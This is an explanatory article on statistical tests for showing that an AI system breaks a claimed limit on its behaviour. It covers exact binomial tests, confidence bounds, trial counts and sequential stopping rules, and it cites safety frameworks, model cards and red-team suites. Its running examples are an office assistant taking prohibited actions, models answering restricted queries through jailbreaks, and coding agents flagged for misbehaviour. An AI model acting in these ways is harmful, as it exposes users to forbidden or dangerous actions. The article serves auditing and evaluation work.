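# Statistical tests for showing that an AI system breaks a claimed bound, and how many trials they need

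## What has to be shown before a claimed bound counts as broken?

A statistical test of a claimed bound uses a limited number of trials to decide whether an AI system exceeds a numerical limit on its behaviour. Developers, vendors and regulators set such limits in safety policies, contracts and rules, such as a failure rate of at most 1%, a gap between two groups of at most five percentage points, or a privacy loss below a given value. Evaluators can't run a system on every input it will meet, so they test a sample. The result depends partly on chance, so a system that keeps within its limit can appear to break it, and vice versa. Hypothesis testing, which is used for the same problem in medicine and manufacturing, quantifies how often chance will mislead the evaluator.

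Suppose a developer claims that its assistant, a language model that does office work with software tools, takes a prohibited action in at most 1% of tasks. An outside evaluator runs 500 tasks and sees a prohibited action in seven of them, or 1.4%. This count alone does not show that the claim is false, because an assistant whose true rate is exactly 1% would take a prohibited action in seven or more of 500 tasks about 24% of the time.

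### The parts of a testable claim

Before it can be tested, a claimed bound must specify an outcome that counts as a violation, a population of inputs, a limit, and a unit of trial, meaning the piece of testing that yields one scored outcome. The violation rate is then the probability that a trial from that population ends in a violation. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research arm of the security company APIsec, Kaur (2026) stresses that this rate depends not only on the model but also on how the evaluator elicits the behaviour, scores the outcomes and samples the trials.

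The outcome needs a name and a rule for scoring it. If the assistant drafts a forbidden payment and then asks the user before sending it, one grader may count a violation and another may not. For this reason, *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a paper on certifying language models using other language models as graders, separates the true failure rate from the rate the grader reports.

The population the prompts come from matters just as much. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found the collected prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. A 4% violation rate on prompts like those in the collections does not contradict a claimed bound of 1% on ordinary office work. It might contradict a bound for attackers' prompts, but Kaur had no large corpus of real attack traffic and draws no conclusion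 about that.

People choose the limit rather than discover it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a certification scheme for regulators, compares it to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which came out of decades of expert deliberation and public commitment.

Evaluators most easily overlook what counts as one trial. In the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, Anthropic reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 test prompts (1.2%). As Kaur points out, Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among them. Users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate the rate per response from the published figures. In red-teaming, where testers deliberately attack a system, Kaur counts a whole campaign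 as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last reply.

Real policies leave some of this unspecified. In the safety framework it used before its June 2026 revision, xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, allowed deployment only if a model kept an "answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". This sets the limit at 5%. xAI also outlined the population, an internal benchmark of biology and chemistry queries that it built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. But it did not specify what counts as an answer, or whether the queries come with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* had already noted the omission about jailbreaks in an earlier edition with the same limit.

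xAI's sentence also doesn't define a trial, so an evaluator could defend counting either responses or queries. Suppose a model answers a restricted query 2% of the time, and an evaluator tries each query five times. The rate per response is 2%, well below the limit. If the evaluator instead counts a query as a violation when any of five independent attempts succeeds, the rate is 9.6%, nearly double the limit.

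The successor framework from xAI (2026), effective 30 June 2026, gives no numbers in its criteria for accepting a risk, so an evaluator has no bound to refute. A published measurement does not by itself supply one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding-agent tasks. An outsider with the same tasks could check that comparison, but it does not commit OpenAI to an upper limit.

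### The claim as a null hypothesis

Once the claim is precise, the evaluator writes it as a null hypothesis, which is rejected only if the data are hard to reconcile with it. If p is the assistant's violation rate, the null hypothesis is p ≤ 0.01 and the alternative is p > 0.01.

A false alarm, or Type I error, occurs when the evaluator declares the bound broken although it holds. The evaluator fixes the permitted probability of this error, α, before testing, and in the running example α is 5%. The evaluator can also miss a real breach, and power is the probability of catching one. Power depends on the true rate, because a rate of 5% is much easier to tell from 1% than a rate of 1.2% is.

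The p-value is the probability that an assistant exactly at the limit would produce at least as many violations as the evaluator saw. The evaluator declares the bound broken if the p-value is at most α. The calculation uses a rate of 1%, the edge of the null hypothesis, because among all assistants that keep the claim, the one at 1% is the most likely to produce a high count. The chance of wrongly declaring the bound broken is therefore even lower for assistants with lower rates. For 500 independent tasks, the p-value is 6.7% for nine violations and 3.1% for ten, so at α = 5% the evaluator declares the bound broken at ten or more. This rule, the exact binomial test, has a power of 54% against an assistant whose true rate is 2% and 93% against one at 3%.

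A p-value of 3.1% means that, if the claim were only just true, data at least this unfavourable to it would occur 3.1% of the time. This is different from the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test.

The same calculation gives a lower confidence bound. The evaluator keeps the ten violations fixed and finds the rate at which ten or more would have a probability of exactly 5%, which is about 1.09%. At any lower rate, that probability would be below 5%, so the test rejects every claimed limit below 1.09%, including 1%. With nine violations, the bound is about 0.94%, and the test does not reject the claim of 1%. The p-value falls below α exactly when the lower confidence bound exceeds the limit, but the bound also gives the rate that the evaluator can say the system exceeds. Ten violations in 500 is a sample rate of 2%, but the evaluator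 can assert only that the true rate exceeds about 1.09%, using a procedure whose bound lands above the true rate at most 5% of the time.

All these figures assume that the 500 tasks are independent draws from the population in the claim. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which treats audits of AI systems as hypothesis tests, Cen and Alur (2024) call this assumption the model and point out that neither the false-alarm rate nor the power is defined without one.

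### Different claims fall to different evidence

Cen and Alur write every requirement in one form, g(f) ≤ 0, where f is the system and g measures how far it exceeds its limit. For the assistant, g is the violation rate minus 0.01. The evidence an evaluator needs still varies a good deal with the kind of claim.

One confirmed case disproves a claim that something never happens, regardless of sample size, so the remaining dispute is over what counts as confirmed. According to Kaur, if a procedure has a 1% chance of reporting a failure from a system that cannot fail that way, one reproduced failure makes the odds that the system can fail that way 100 times higher.

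A single harmful response, however vivid, may refute the claim that a system never produces one, yet not count against a claimed rate of "at most 1%", and may even support it slightly. Kaur compares harm rates of 1% and 0.5% after 520 prompts. If exactly one response is harmful, the result favors the *lower* rate by a factor of nearly seven, because a system with a 1% rate should have produced about five.

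A claimed limit on an average rate counts as broken when the lower confidence bound on that rate exceeds the limit, as in the calculation above. But an average can stay within the limit even when failures are concentrated in one kind of task. Suppose 5% of the assistant's tasks involve payments, and it misbehaves in 10% of those and 0.5% of the rest. The average is 0.975%, so the developer's claim is true.

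If the developer had claimed at most 1% in every category of task, the payment tasks alone would refute the claim. Cen and Alur express worst-case requirements like this one as a condition that the largest loss over a set of inputs must not exceed the limit. One category above the limit is enough to break such a claim, but testing many categories raises the chance of a false alarm. An evaluator who runs separate tests at α = 5% on twenty independent categories, all exactly at the limit, has up to a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The evaluator therefore has to name the category before seeing the data or apply a stricter α to each one.

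A claim about a difference concerns two rates, and it can be broken even if neither rate is high. Cen and Alur's example is statistical parity, which requires a classifier to select members of two groups at rates that differ by no more than a fixed amount. A hiring tool that selects 40% of one group and 33% of another breaks a five-point limit. The evaluator has to put a lower confidence bound on the gap, and with independent samples the estimated gap includes sampling error from both rates. Claims that one model is safer than another by a given margin have the same structure.

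Differential privacy, the standard mathematical definition of privacy for systems that learn from personal data, compares a system's outputs on two datasets that differ in one person's record. A guarantee with privacy loss ε means that no set of outputs is more than e^ε times as probable with one dataset as with the other (many versions add a small allowance, δ). Cen and Alur note in *AI Auditing and the Access Question* that this guarantee fits the same form, g(f) ≤ 0. With ε = 1 and no allowance, the permitted factor is about 2.72, so an output that occurs three times in a thousand with a person's record and once in a thousand without it breaks the guarantee, even though it is rare in both cases. To show this, the evaluator needs a lower confidence bound on the larger probability that is more than 2.72 times an upper confidence bound on the smaller one.

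### Refutation, confirmation and the burden of proof

The seven violations in 500 tasks gave a p-value of 24%, so the evaluator cannot reject the claim. This does not confirm the claim, because an evaluator who ran only five tasks and saw no violations could not reject it either. To show that the claim is true, the evaluator has to reverse the hypotheses, taking p > 0.01 as the null, and find few enough violations to reject it. With 500 tasks that means at most one violation, which would happen only 4% of the time if the assistant's true rate were 1%.

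| Violations in 500 tasks | If the starting presumption is that the bound holds | If the starting presumption is that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Claim stands | Claim shown, at a 5% error rate |
| 2 to 9 | Claim stands | Claim not shown |
| 10 or more | Claim refuted, at a 5% false-alarm rate | Claim not shown |

With two to nine violations, the data don't settle whether the bound is broken, so the result depends on the auditor's initial presumption. Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, and the evidence needed to reject it to the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes compliance, the burden falls on the auditor, and the company has little reason to hand over data because weak evidence protects it. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the company must supply enough evidence to overturn that presumption, so withholding data hurts its case.

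Cen and Alur give the example of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. They read the law as requiring "statistically significant" audits without naming the null hypothesis. A significant result can only reject a null hypothesis, so if the null is that the tool is unbiased, an unbiased tool can produce a significant result only through a false alarm. An employer with an unbiased tool who is told to add data until the audit is significant could keep adding it almost indefinitely.

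*Bounding the Black Box* puts the burden of proof on the developer. A system is certified only if an upper bound on its failure probability does not exceed the authority's limit. If the limit is 1%, even an assistant with a true violation rate of 0.5% has only a 29% chance of passing a 500-task test, which allows at most one violation. Its developer would have to fund many more trials to be reasonably sure of passing. If the system is instead presumed compliant, the evaluator has to fund enough trials to catch an assistant with a true rate of 2% more than about half the time.

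xAI's old limit fits neither scheme neatly. As a condition for deployment it seems to put the burden on xAI, but the company named no test, no error rate and no minimum number of queries. On a plain reading, one answer in 21 restricted queries would have met it.

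## Which test fits a fixed number of trials, and how many trials does it need?

An evaluator who fixes the number of trials in advance can use the exact binomial test, which produced the 500-task figures above. It keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α for every sample size and every limit. Most statistical software also offers quicker approximations, but these can be very inaccurate when the limit is around 1% or lower.

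### How the exact test works

Suppose the evaluator runs n independent tasks, each with probability p of ending in a violation. Any particular sequence with k violations has probability p^k (1 − p)^(n − k). If C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k tasks out of n, the number of violations X follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)

To test a limit p₀, the evaluator sets p = p₀ and finds the critical count c, the smallest count for which P(X ≥ c) is at most α. The evaluator declares the bound broken if the run produces c or more violations.

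With 300 tasks and a limit of 1%, an assistant exactly at the limit averages three violations. The probability of five or more is 18.4%, of six or more 8.3%, and of seven or more 3.3%. At α = 5%, the critical count is therefore seven. The real false-alarm rate is 3.3% because no whole-number count gives exactly 5%.

A false alarm is less likely when the assistant's violation rate p is below the limit than when it is at the limit. To see why, suppose each task gets a random number between 0 and 1, and the assistant commits a violation whenever that number is below p. Lowering p can then remove violations but never add any.

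The test's power is the same sum, calculated with the true rate instead of the limit. With 300 tasks and a critical count of seven, the power is 39% if the true rate is 2%, about 80% if it is 3%, and 99% if it is 5%.

The random numbers also give the lower confidence bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. There are at least k violations exactly when the k-th smallest of the n random numbers is below p. This number follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, so the lower bound is the 5th percentile of that distribution. Krishnamoorthy and Peng give the bound in this form in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*. In 300 tasks, the bound is 0.87% for six violations and 1.10% for seven, so at least seven are needed to refute the claim.

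*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for regression-testing AI agents, contains a short proof that verdicts based on this bound keep their error rate. In the running example, a false alarm requires the true rate to be at most 1% and the lower bound to be above 1%. The bound is then above the true rate, which happens with probability at most α. In practice, *AgentAssay* uses the Wilson interval, described below, on the grounds that its coverage is similar, but the proof does not apply to that interval.

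Evaluators also need to check whether a published bound is one-sided. An ordinary 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its lower end for seven violations in 300 is 0.94%, and the same data no longer refute the claim. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a study of unsupported claims by two language models with tools, states that each end of its bracketed intervals is a separate one-sided 95% bound.

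### Why the usual error bars fail at low counts

Most error bars on language-model evaluations rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent outcomes approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The resulting formula is the Wald interval. Its one-sided 95% lower bound is p̂ − 1.645 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed violation rate and n is the number of trials.

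With no violations, the square root is zero and the interval is a single point at zero, which wrongly implies that the rate is known to be exactly zero. With one or two violations, the lower bound is negative in any run of more than a handful of tasks. An evaluator who sees fewer than three violations in such a run therefore can't use this formula to refute any limit, however small.

Larger samples do not reliably fix the problem. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the interval's coverage, the share of repeated experiments in which it contains the true rate. When the true rate is 0.5%, the nominal 95% interval has 94.5% coverage with 591 trials, but only 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from experiments with exactly one violation, which make up about 15% of the total. In these experiments, the upper end of the interval is just above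 0.5% with 591 trials and just below it with 592, so with 592 trials the interval always misses the true rate.

Misses of this kind make a system look safer than it is, which is most dangerous when someone uses the upper end of the interval to certify the system. When an evaluator is trying to refute a claim, the Wald formula is too conservative and loses power, as the table shows for 300 tasks and a limit of 1%.

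| Method for the 95% lower bound | Violations needed in 300 tasks | False-alarm rate if the true rate is 1% | Power if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 7 | 3.3% | 80% |
| Wald | 8 | 1.1% | 68% |
| Wilson | 6 | 8.3% | 89% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 6 | 8.3% | 89% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 7 | 3.3% | 80% |

The Wilson interval, also called the score interval, keeps the normal curve but calculates the spread from the limit under test instead of the observed rate. For 300 tasks, it rejects the claim when the violation count reaches 3 + 1.645 √2.97, or 5.83, which in practice means six. But an assistant at the limit has six or more violations 8.3% of the time, because at low rates the binomial distribution is skewed, with a longer upper tail than the normal curve.

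Krishnamoorthy and Peng compared one-sided Wilson score tests with exact tests across many sample sizes. The score test had more power only when its false-alarm rate exceeded α, and was otherwise identical to the exact test. An evaluator who must keep that rate within α therefore needs the same number of trials with either test.

Bayesian intervals start from a prior, a distribution describing which rates are plausible before the test, and update it with the data. A uniform prior makes every rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible. The resulting lower bound for k violations in n tasks equals the Clopper–Pearson bound for k + 1 violations in n + 1 tasks, so using this prior is equivalent to adding one task with a violation to the data. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 100%, adds about half a violation. For six violations in 300 tasks, its lower bound is 0.99%, just below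 the limit.

Much current advice on language-model evaluation favours Wilson or Bayesian intervals. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, drawing each model's true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and uniform-prior Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time, and the paper recommends both over Clopper–Pearson, which it calls overly conservative.

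The simulation supports that advice for error bars on benchmark scores. It is weak evidence about a claimed limit of 1%, since only about one in a hundred of the simulated models would have had an error rate below 1%. A uniform-prior Bayesian interval has the right coverage by construction when averaged over accuracies drawn from its own prior. That average doesn't guarantee the false-alarm rate for an assistant whose error rate is exactly 1%, which is the rate the test promises to control. A uniform prior also assigns a 99% probability to the claim being false before the evaluator runs any tasks. Bowyer and colleagues tried mismatched priors and found that Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the central-limit intervals, but this is a lower standard than a guaranteed false-alarm rate.

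According to *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021), nearly all work on two-sided intervals accepts coverage that sometimes falls below the stated level, provided it stays close. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for 40 trials or fewer on these grounds, but they warn that one-sided bounds behave differently because the error from skewness can exceed the error from whole-number counts. *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* (2009) also gives skewness as the reason one-sided intervals are harder to construct. A refutation needs only the lower bound, so good two-sided coverage is weak evidence that a method suits it.

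The exact test can use the rest of α by deciding borderline cases at random. In the 300-task example, the evaluator would always declare a breach at seven or more violations, and would declare one with probability 34% at six. This brings the false-alarm rate to exactly 5% and raises power at a true violation rate of 3% from 80% to 83%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes a randomised bound of this kind for comparing robot policies. Randomising is a poor fit for a public accusation, because two evaluators with identical data could reach opposite verdicts.

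### Finding the number of trials

To plan a run, the evaluator chooses the limit (p₀), the false-alarm rate (α), the smallest breach worth detecting (p₁), and the required power. For each number of trials n, the evaluator finds the critical count c from p₀ and α, then computes the power, P(X ≥ c) at p = p₁. The run needs the smallest n that reaches the required power.

Finding the smallest adequate sample takes a search because power does not rise steadily with n. With a limit of 1% and a true rate of 3%, a run of 262 tasks has a critical count of six and a power of 79.98%. One more task raises the false-alarm rate at six violations to 5.04%, so the critical count becomes seven and power falls to 68%. Power first reaches 80% at 301 tasks. Because of these drops, other search methods can overshoot the smallest adequate sample, so Krishnamoorthy and Peng recommend searching upwards from a small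 n.

A formula based on the normal approximation gives a starting value:

n ≈ [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here z_α is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate, and z_β is 0.842 for 80% power. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which proposes a method for testing AI systems, uses the same kind of normal quantiles to decide how many test cases would support a claimed failure probability. In Krishnamoorthy and Peng's comparisons, with limits between 30% and 90%, the formula gave a number of tasks within about 10% of the exact one. It is less accurate at low limits. For a limit of 1% and a true rate of 3%, it gives 236 tasks when the exact test needs 301, and with 236 tasks the exact test has a power of only 71%.

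A second approximation explains what determines the answer. If the true rate is 3%, each violation is three times as probable under the true rate as under the claimed 1%, and each clean task is 0.98 times as probable. The evidence against the claim is the product of these factors. Relative entropy is the average amount that one trial adds to the logarithm of that product:

D(p₁‖p₀) = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

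For a true rate of 3% against a claimed bound of 1%, the KL divergence is 0.0132 per task. As a rough rule, the total across all tasks should reach ln(1/α), which is 3.0 at α = 5%, so the test needs 3.0/0.0132, or about 228 tasks. This is close to the normal formula's answer only because the power is set at 80%, and higher power needs more trials than the rule suggests.

Relative entropy also sets a lower limit on the average number of trials any test needs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) states this classical result for certifying one rate while excluding a higher one, and exchanging the two rates makes it apply to refutation. The average must be at least d/D, where D is as above and d is the relative entropy between two coins that land heads with probabilities equal to the power and the false-alarm rate. With 80% power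 and α = 5%, d is 1.91 and the limit is 145 tasks. The exact test needs about twice as many, although the limit also covers designs that stop early.

### How the number grows

The formula for D gives two scaling laws. The first applies when the true rate is a fixed multiple R of the limit p₀. When p₀ is small, D is approximately p₀(R ln R − R + 1), so the number of trials needed is proportional to 1/p₀. The exact test scales in the same way. According to an MIT statistics handout, when there are many trials and p is small, the number of violations approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number, np. A limit ten times lower therefore needs ten times as many trials to give the same expected count.

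The table gives the smallest number of trials at which the exact test has at least 80% power at α = 5%. The bottom row gives the critical count, which is the same for all three limits.

| Claimed limit | True rate 1.5 times the limit | 2 times | 3 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,011 | 905 | 301 | 29 |
| 0.1% | 30,133 | 9,061 | 3,024 | 299 |
| 0.01% | 301,349 | 90,624 | 30,250 | 2,994 |
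| Violations needed | 40 | 15 | 7 | 2 |

An evaluator who accepts slightly less power needs fewer trials than the top row lists. For example, 848 tasks give 79.9% power against a true rate of 2%.

The largest of the eight red-team suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. If every prompt counted as an independent draw from the population in the claim, that suite would be large enough to detect a system whose true rate is twice a claimed limit of 1%, but not one whose true rate is three times a limit of 0.1%.

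The other law applies when the true rate is close to the limit. D is then approximately (p₁ − p₀)²/(2p₀(1 − p₀)), so the number of trials grows as one over the square of the gap, and halving the gap takes nearly four times as many trials. With a limit of 1%, a true rate of 2% needs 905 tasks and one of 1.5% needs 3,011. The normal formula gives about 10,600 for 1.25% and about 63,000 for 1.1%. Singh gives an extreme case from an experiment with 40 trials of a simulated robot task, in which the event of interest occurs 45% of the time. Excluding a rate one percentage point higher would take about 22,942 trials on average, with stricter error rates than those used here.

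A published plan for a medical classifier shows how much depends on the assumed true rate. Bayizere (2026), in *KinyaMed*, planned the evaluation of a system that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, by urgency. One requirement was that the system recognise at least 91% of critical cases. Bayizere calculated the number of critical cases needed to demonstrate this with 80% power, using the lower end of a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval:

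| Assumed true share recognised | Margin above the 91% threshold | Critical cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 6 points | 145 |
| 95% | 4 points | 365 |
| 93% | 2 points | 1,535 |

Halving the margin from four points to two multiplies the number of cases needed by 4.2, close to the factor of four expected from the law. Showing that the system meets a second requirement, that it label fewer than 1% of critical cases as routine, takes 720 cases if the true rate is 0.2% and 2,470 if it is 0.5%.

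Bayizere's calculations are for showing that a system meets its thresholds. The same arithmetic works for showing a breach, but the burden of proof then falls on the evaluator. Bayizere also required the power to stay above 80% for the next nine sample sizes, so that the plan would not depend on a temporary peak in power like the one near 262 tasks. The figures assume independent cases, but many of the project's test messages are variations on the same few sentences, so Bayizere calls the figures "a floor on a floor".

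### When one violation is enough

In the earlier example, a single harmful response in 520 prompts slightly favoured a rate of 0.5% over 1%. But if the developer claims a limit of 1 in 10,000, a single violation can refute the claim.

An assistant exactly at this limit gets through n tasks without a violation with probability 0.9999^n. The chance of at least one violation stays below 5% for n up to 512, so one violation in a planned run of at most that length is enough to reject the bound at α = 5%. StrongREJECT, one of the suites in Kaur's review, has 313 prompts, and a single violation in a run of that length has a p-value of 3.1%. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the p-value is 5.07%, slightly too high to reject the bound.

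The evaluator has to fix the number of tasks before the run starts. Someone who plans 5,000 tasks but stops after seeing a violation at the 400th cannot report the result as a run of 400, because an assistant exactly at the limit has a 39% chance of at least one violation in 5,000 tasks. Stopping early without raising the false-alarm rate requires a different kind of test.

Even when the evaluator follows the plan, the single-violation design usually misses a breach unless the true rate is far above the limit. If the true rate is R times the limit, the chance of seeing no violations in 512 tasks is about 0.95^R. A true rate of 1 in 1,000 is 10 times the limit, which gives a power of only 40%. Power reaches 80% only when the true rate is more than 31 times the limit.

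Requiring a second violation allows a much longer run at the same false-alarm rate, and most of the added power comes from the extra trials. For a limit of 1 in 10,000 and α = 5%, the longest permissible runs are:

| Violations required | Longest run | Power if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Power if the true rate is 3 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 40% | 14% |
| 2 | 3,553 | 87% | 29% |
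| 3 | 8,177 | 99% | 44% |

An evaluator who can run only 500 tasks can validly show that an assistant breaks the bound, but will miss an assistant whose violation rate is ten times the limit more than half the time. If the evaluator runs seven times as many tasks and requires at least two violations to reject the bound, the test catches that assistant 87% of the time.

The approximate methods perform worst in this setting. With the Wald formula, one violation is never enough to refute the claim. With the Wilson bound, one violation in up to 2,231 tasks is enough, although an assistant exactly at the limit would produce at least one violation in 20% of runs that long. The Jeffreys bound, which matched the exact test in the 300-task example, refutes the claim after one violation in up to about 1,760 tasks, with a false-alarm rate of 16%. With a uniform prior, one violation in 3,552 tasks is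 enough, and the false-alarm rate is 30%, six times the rate that the evaluator promised.

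## How can testing stop early without raising the false-alarm rate?

Stopping early is harmless when the remaining tasks can't change the verdict. In the 300-task test of the 1% claim, seven violations are enough to declare the bound broken, so if the seventh comes at task 190, the evaluator can skip the last 110. Stopping at the seventh violation doesn't change the false-alarm rate or the power, and it shortens the test to about 220 tasks on average if the assistant's true violation rate is 3%.

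False alarms rise when the evaluator also accepts smaller violation counts that would have been enough in a shorter test, as in the earlier example of a single violation at the 400th of 5,000 planned tasks.

### Checking an ordinary p-value again and again

Suppose the evaluator recalculates the exact p-value after every task and stops as soon as it is 5% or lower. The test then stops if there is one violation in the first five tasks, two in the first 35, three in the first 82, and so on. An assistant exactly at the limit has less than a 5% chance of meeting each condition, but its chance of meeting at least one, and so causing a false alarm, is about 16% within 300 tasks and 18% within 500.

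Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated probabilities of this kind in 1969. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014), a blog post that repeats their binomial calculation by simulation, tests whether a fair coin is fair after every toss, at a nominal 5%. The test wrongly rejects fairness in about 17% of runs within 50 tosses and 23% within 100. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the figures for two equally good treatments with normally distributed outcomes, tested at 5% at equally spaced points:

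| Number of looks at the data | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The chance of a false alarm rises more slowly with repeated looks than with separate experiments, because each look reuses the earlier data. Albers (2019) points out in *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing* that ten independent tests would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time, compared with 19% for ten looks at one growing sample. But the chance still approaches 100% as the looks continue. Measured in standard errors, the gap between the observed and expected counts keeps fluctuating, and its largest swings grow slowly without limit, so an evaluator who keeps testing will eventually see it cross any fixed threshold.

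Checking the sample size before stopping does not solve this problem. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, simulated users who stop only if the p-value is below 5% and a sample-size calculation based on the effect seen so far shows that they have enough data. Their false-alarm rate was still more than double the nominal rate at 10,000 observations. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (2026), a study of clinical trials, finds that Bayesian designs with unadjusted interim analyses also inflate the false-alarm rate, and by the same amount as frequentist designs when the prior is uninformative. A prior concentrated on "no effect" slows the inflation but reduces power.

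The practice is common even where the stakes are high. Pocock reports a survey of 40 cancer trials in which 33 teams had analysed results while the trial was running. Of the 38 teams that answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had no such rule. In surveys that Albers cites, about half of psychologists admitted to collecting data until the result was significant.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

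A test can allow a check after every trial if its thresholds take those checks into account. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the best-known example, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two specific rates, here the claimed limit p₀ = 1% and a breach worth detecting, p₁ = 3%. After n tasks with k violations, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = (p₁/p₀)^k × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n − k)

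The likelihood ratio Λ starts at 1 and is multiplied after each task by the matching factor from the previous section, 3 for a violation and about 0.98 for a clean task. The evaluator declares the bound broken when Λ reaches an upper threshold A, lets the claim stand when Λ falls to a lower threshold B, and otherwise runs another task.

If Λ equals A when a run ends at the upper threshold, that run is A times as probable at a true rate of 3% as at 1%. Adding up all such runs, the power is A times the false-alarm rate, so for a power of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, A is 0.80/0.05 = 16. The same reasoning for runs that end at the lower threshold gives B = 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

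The evaluator can convert these thresholds into counts. The evaluator concludes that the bound is broken if the assistant commits three violations within 28 tasks, four within 83 or five within 138, and each further violation extends the limit by about 55 tasks. The claim stands if the first 77 tasks contain no violations or the first 132 contain only one.

Wald's approximation also gives the average number of tasks the test takes. At a true rate of 3%, ln Λ ends at ln 16 with probability 80% and at ln 0.21 with probability 20%, so its average final value is 1.91. Dividing this by the relative entropy of 0.0132 per task gives 145 tasks, which is the theoretical minimum from the previous section.

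The real test takes somewhat longer. Each violation triples Λ, so the ratio usually jumps past 16 instead of landing on it, which is called overshoot. With overshoot included, the test averages about 170 tasks at a true rate of 3%, with a power of 80% and a false-alarm rate of only 3.4%. If the assistant is exactly at the limit, the average is about 150 tasks. The test is slowest at a rate between these two, about 1.8%, where ln Λ on average neither rises nor falls and the test takes about 220 tasks on average.

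Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that when the true rate is either of the two chosen rates, no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer trials on average. But a single run has no maximum length. At a true rate of 3%, about one run in eight is still undecided after 300 tasks.

The optimality also assumes thresholds that match the real error rates exactly. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, warn that Wald's formulas for A and B, which common software packages use, guarantee neither the false-alarm rate nor the power. With the error rates chosen here, the formulas guarantee only that the false-alarm rate is at most 6.25%. The real rate is lower in this example because violations cause large jumps in the likelihood ratio. An evaluator who needs a guarantee can use A = 1/α = 20 and B = 0.20, which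 raises the average number of tasks to about 185 when the true rate is 3%.

### A few planned looks

Checking after every trial is impractical if results arrive in batches or scoring takes weeks. Medical researchers faced this problem in cancer trials and developed group-sequential designs, which allow a few checks, planned in advance, and set a stricter threshold for each than a single test would use.

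Pocock's version uses the same p-value threshold at every look. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the threshold is 2.94% with two looks, 1.58% with five and 1.06% with ten. His example is a lymphoma trial that compared two drug combinations over five looks. The last look gave a p-value below 5% but above 1.58%, so he called the advantage of one combination "interesting but inconclusive".

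O'Brien and Fleming's version (1979) starts very strict and then relaxes. With three equally spaced looks, it requires p-values below about 0.05%, 1.4% and 4.5%. Early stopping is rarer, but the last look is almost as powerful as a single fixed test. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) reports that most trial statisticians favoured conservative boundaries like this one by the late 1990s or early 2000s. It also describes the alpha-spending function of Lan and DeMets (1983), which lets investigators choose when to look as long as they fix in advance how quickly they use up the permitted false-alarm rate.

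For the 1% claim, the evaluator can work out a group-sequential design exactly from binomial probabilities. Suppose the looks come after 100, 200 and 300 tasks. Pocock's level for three looks is 2.21%, which requires four, six and eight violations. Because counts are whole numbers, this leaves part of the 5% unused, and the last threshold can drop to seven:

| Look | Violations needed | Chance of stopping here if the true rate is 1% | Chance of stopping here if the true rate is 3% |
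|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 tasks | 4 | 1.8% | 35% |
| After 200 tasks | 6 | 1.0% | 24% |
| After 300 tasks | 7 | 1.9% | 22% |
| Total | | 4.7% | 81% |

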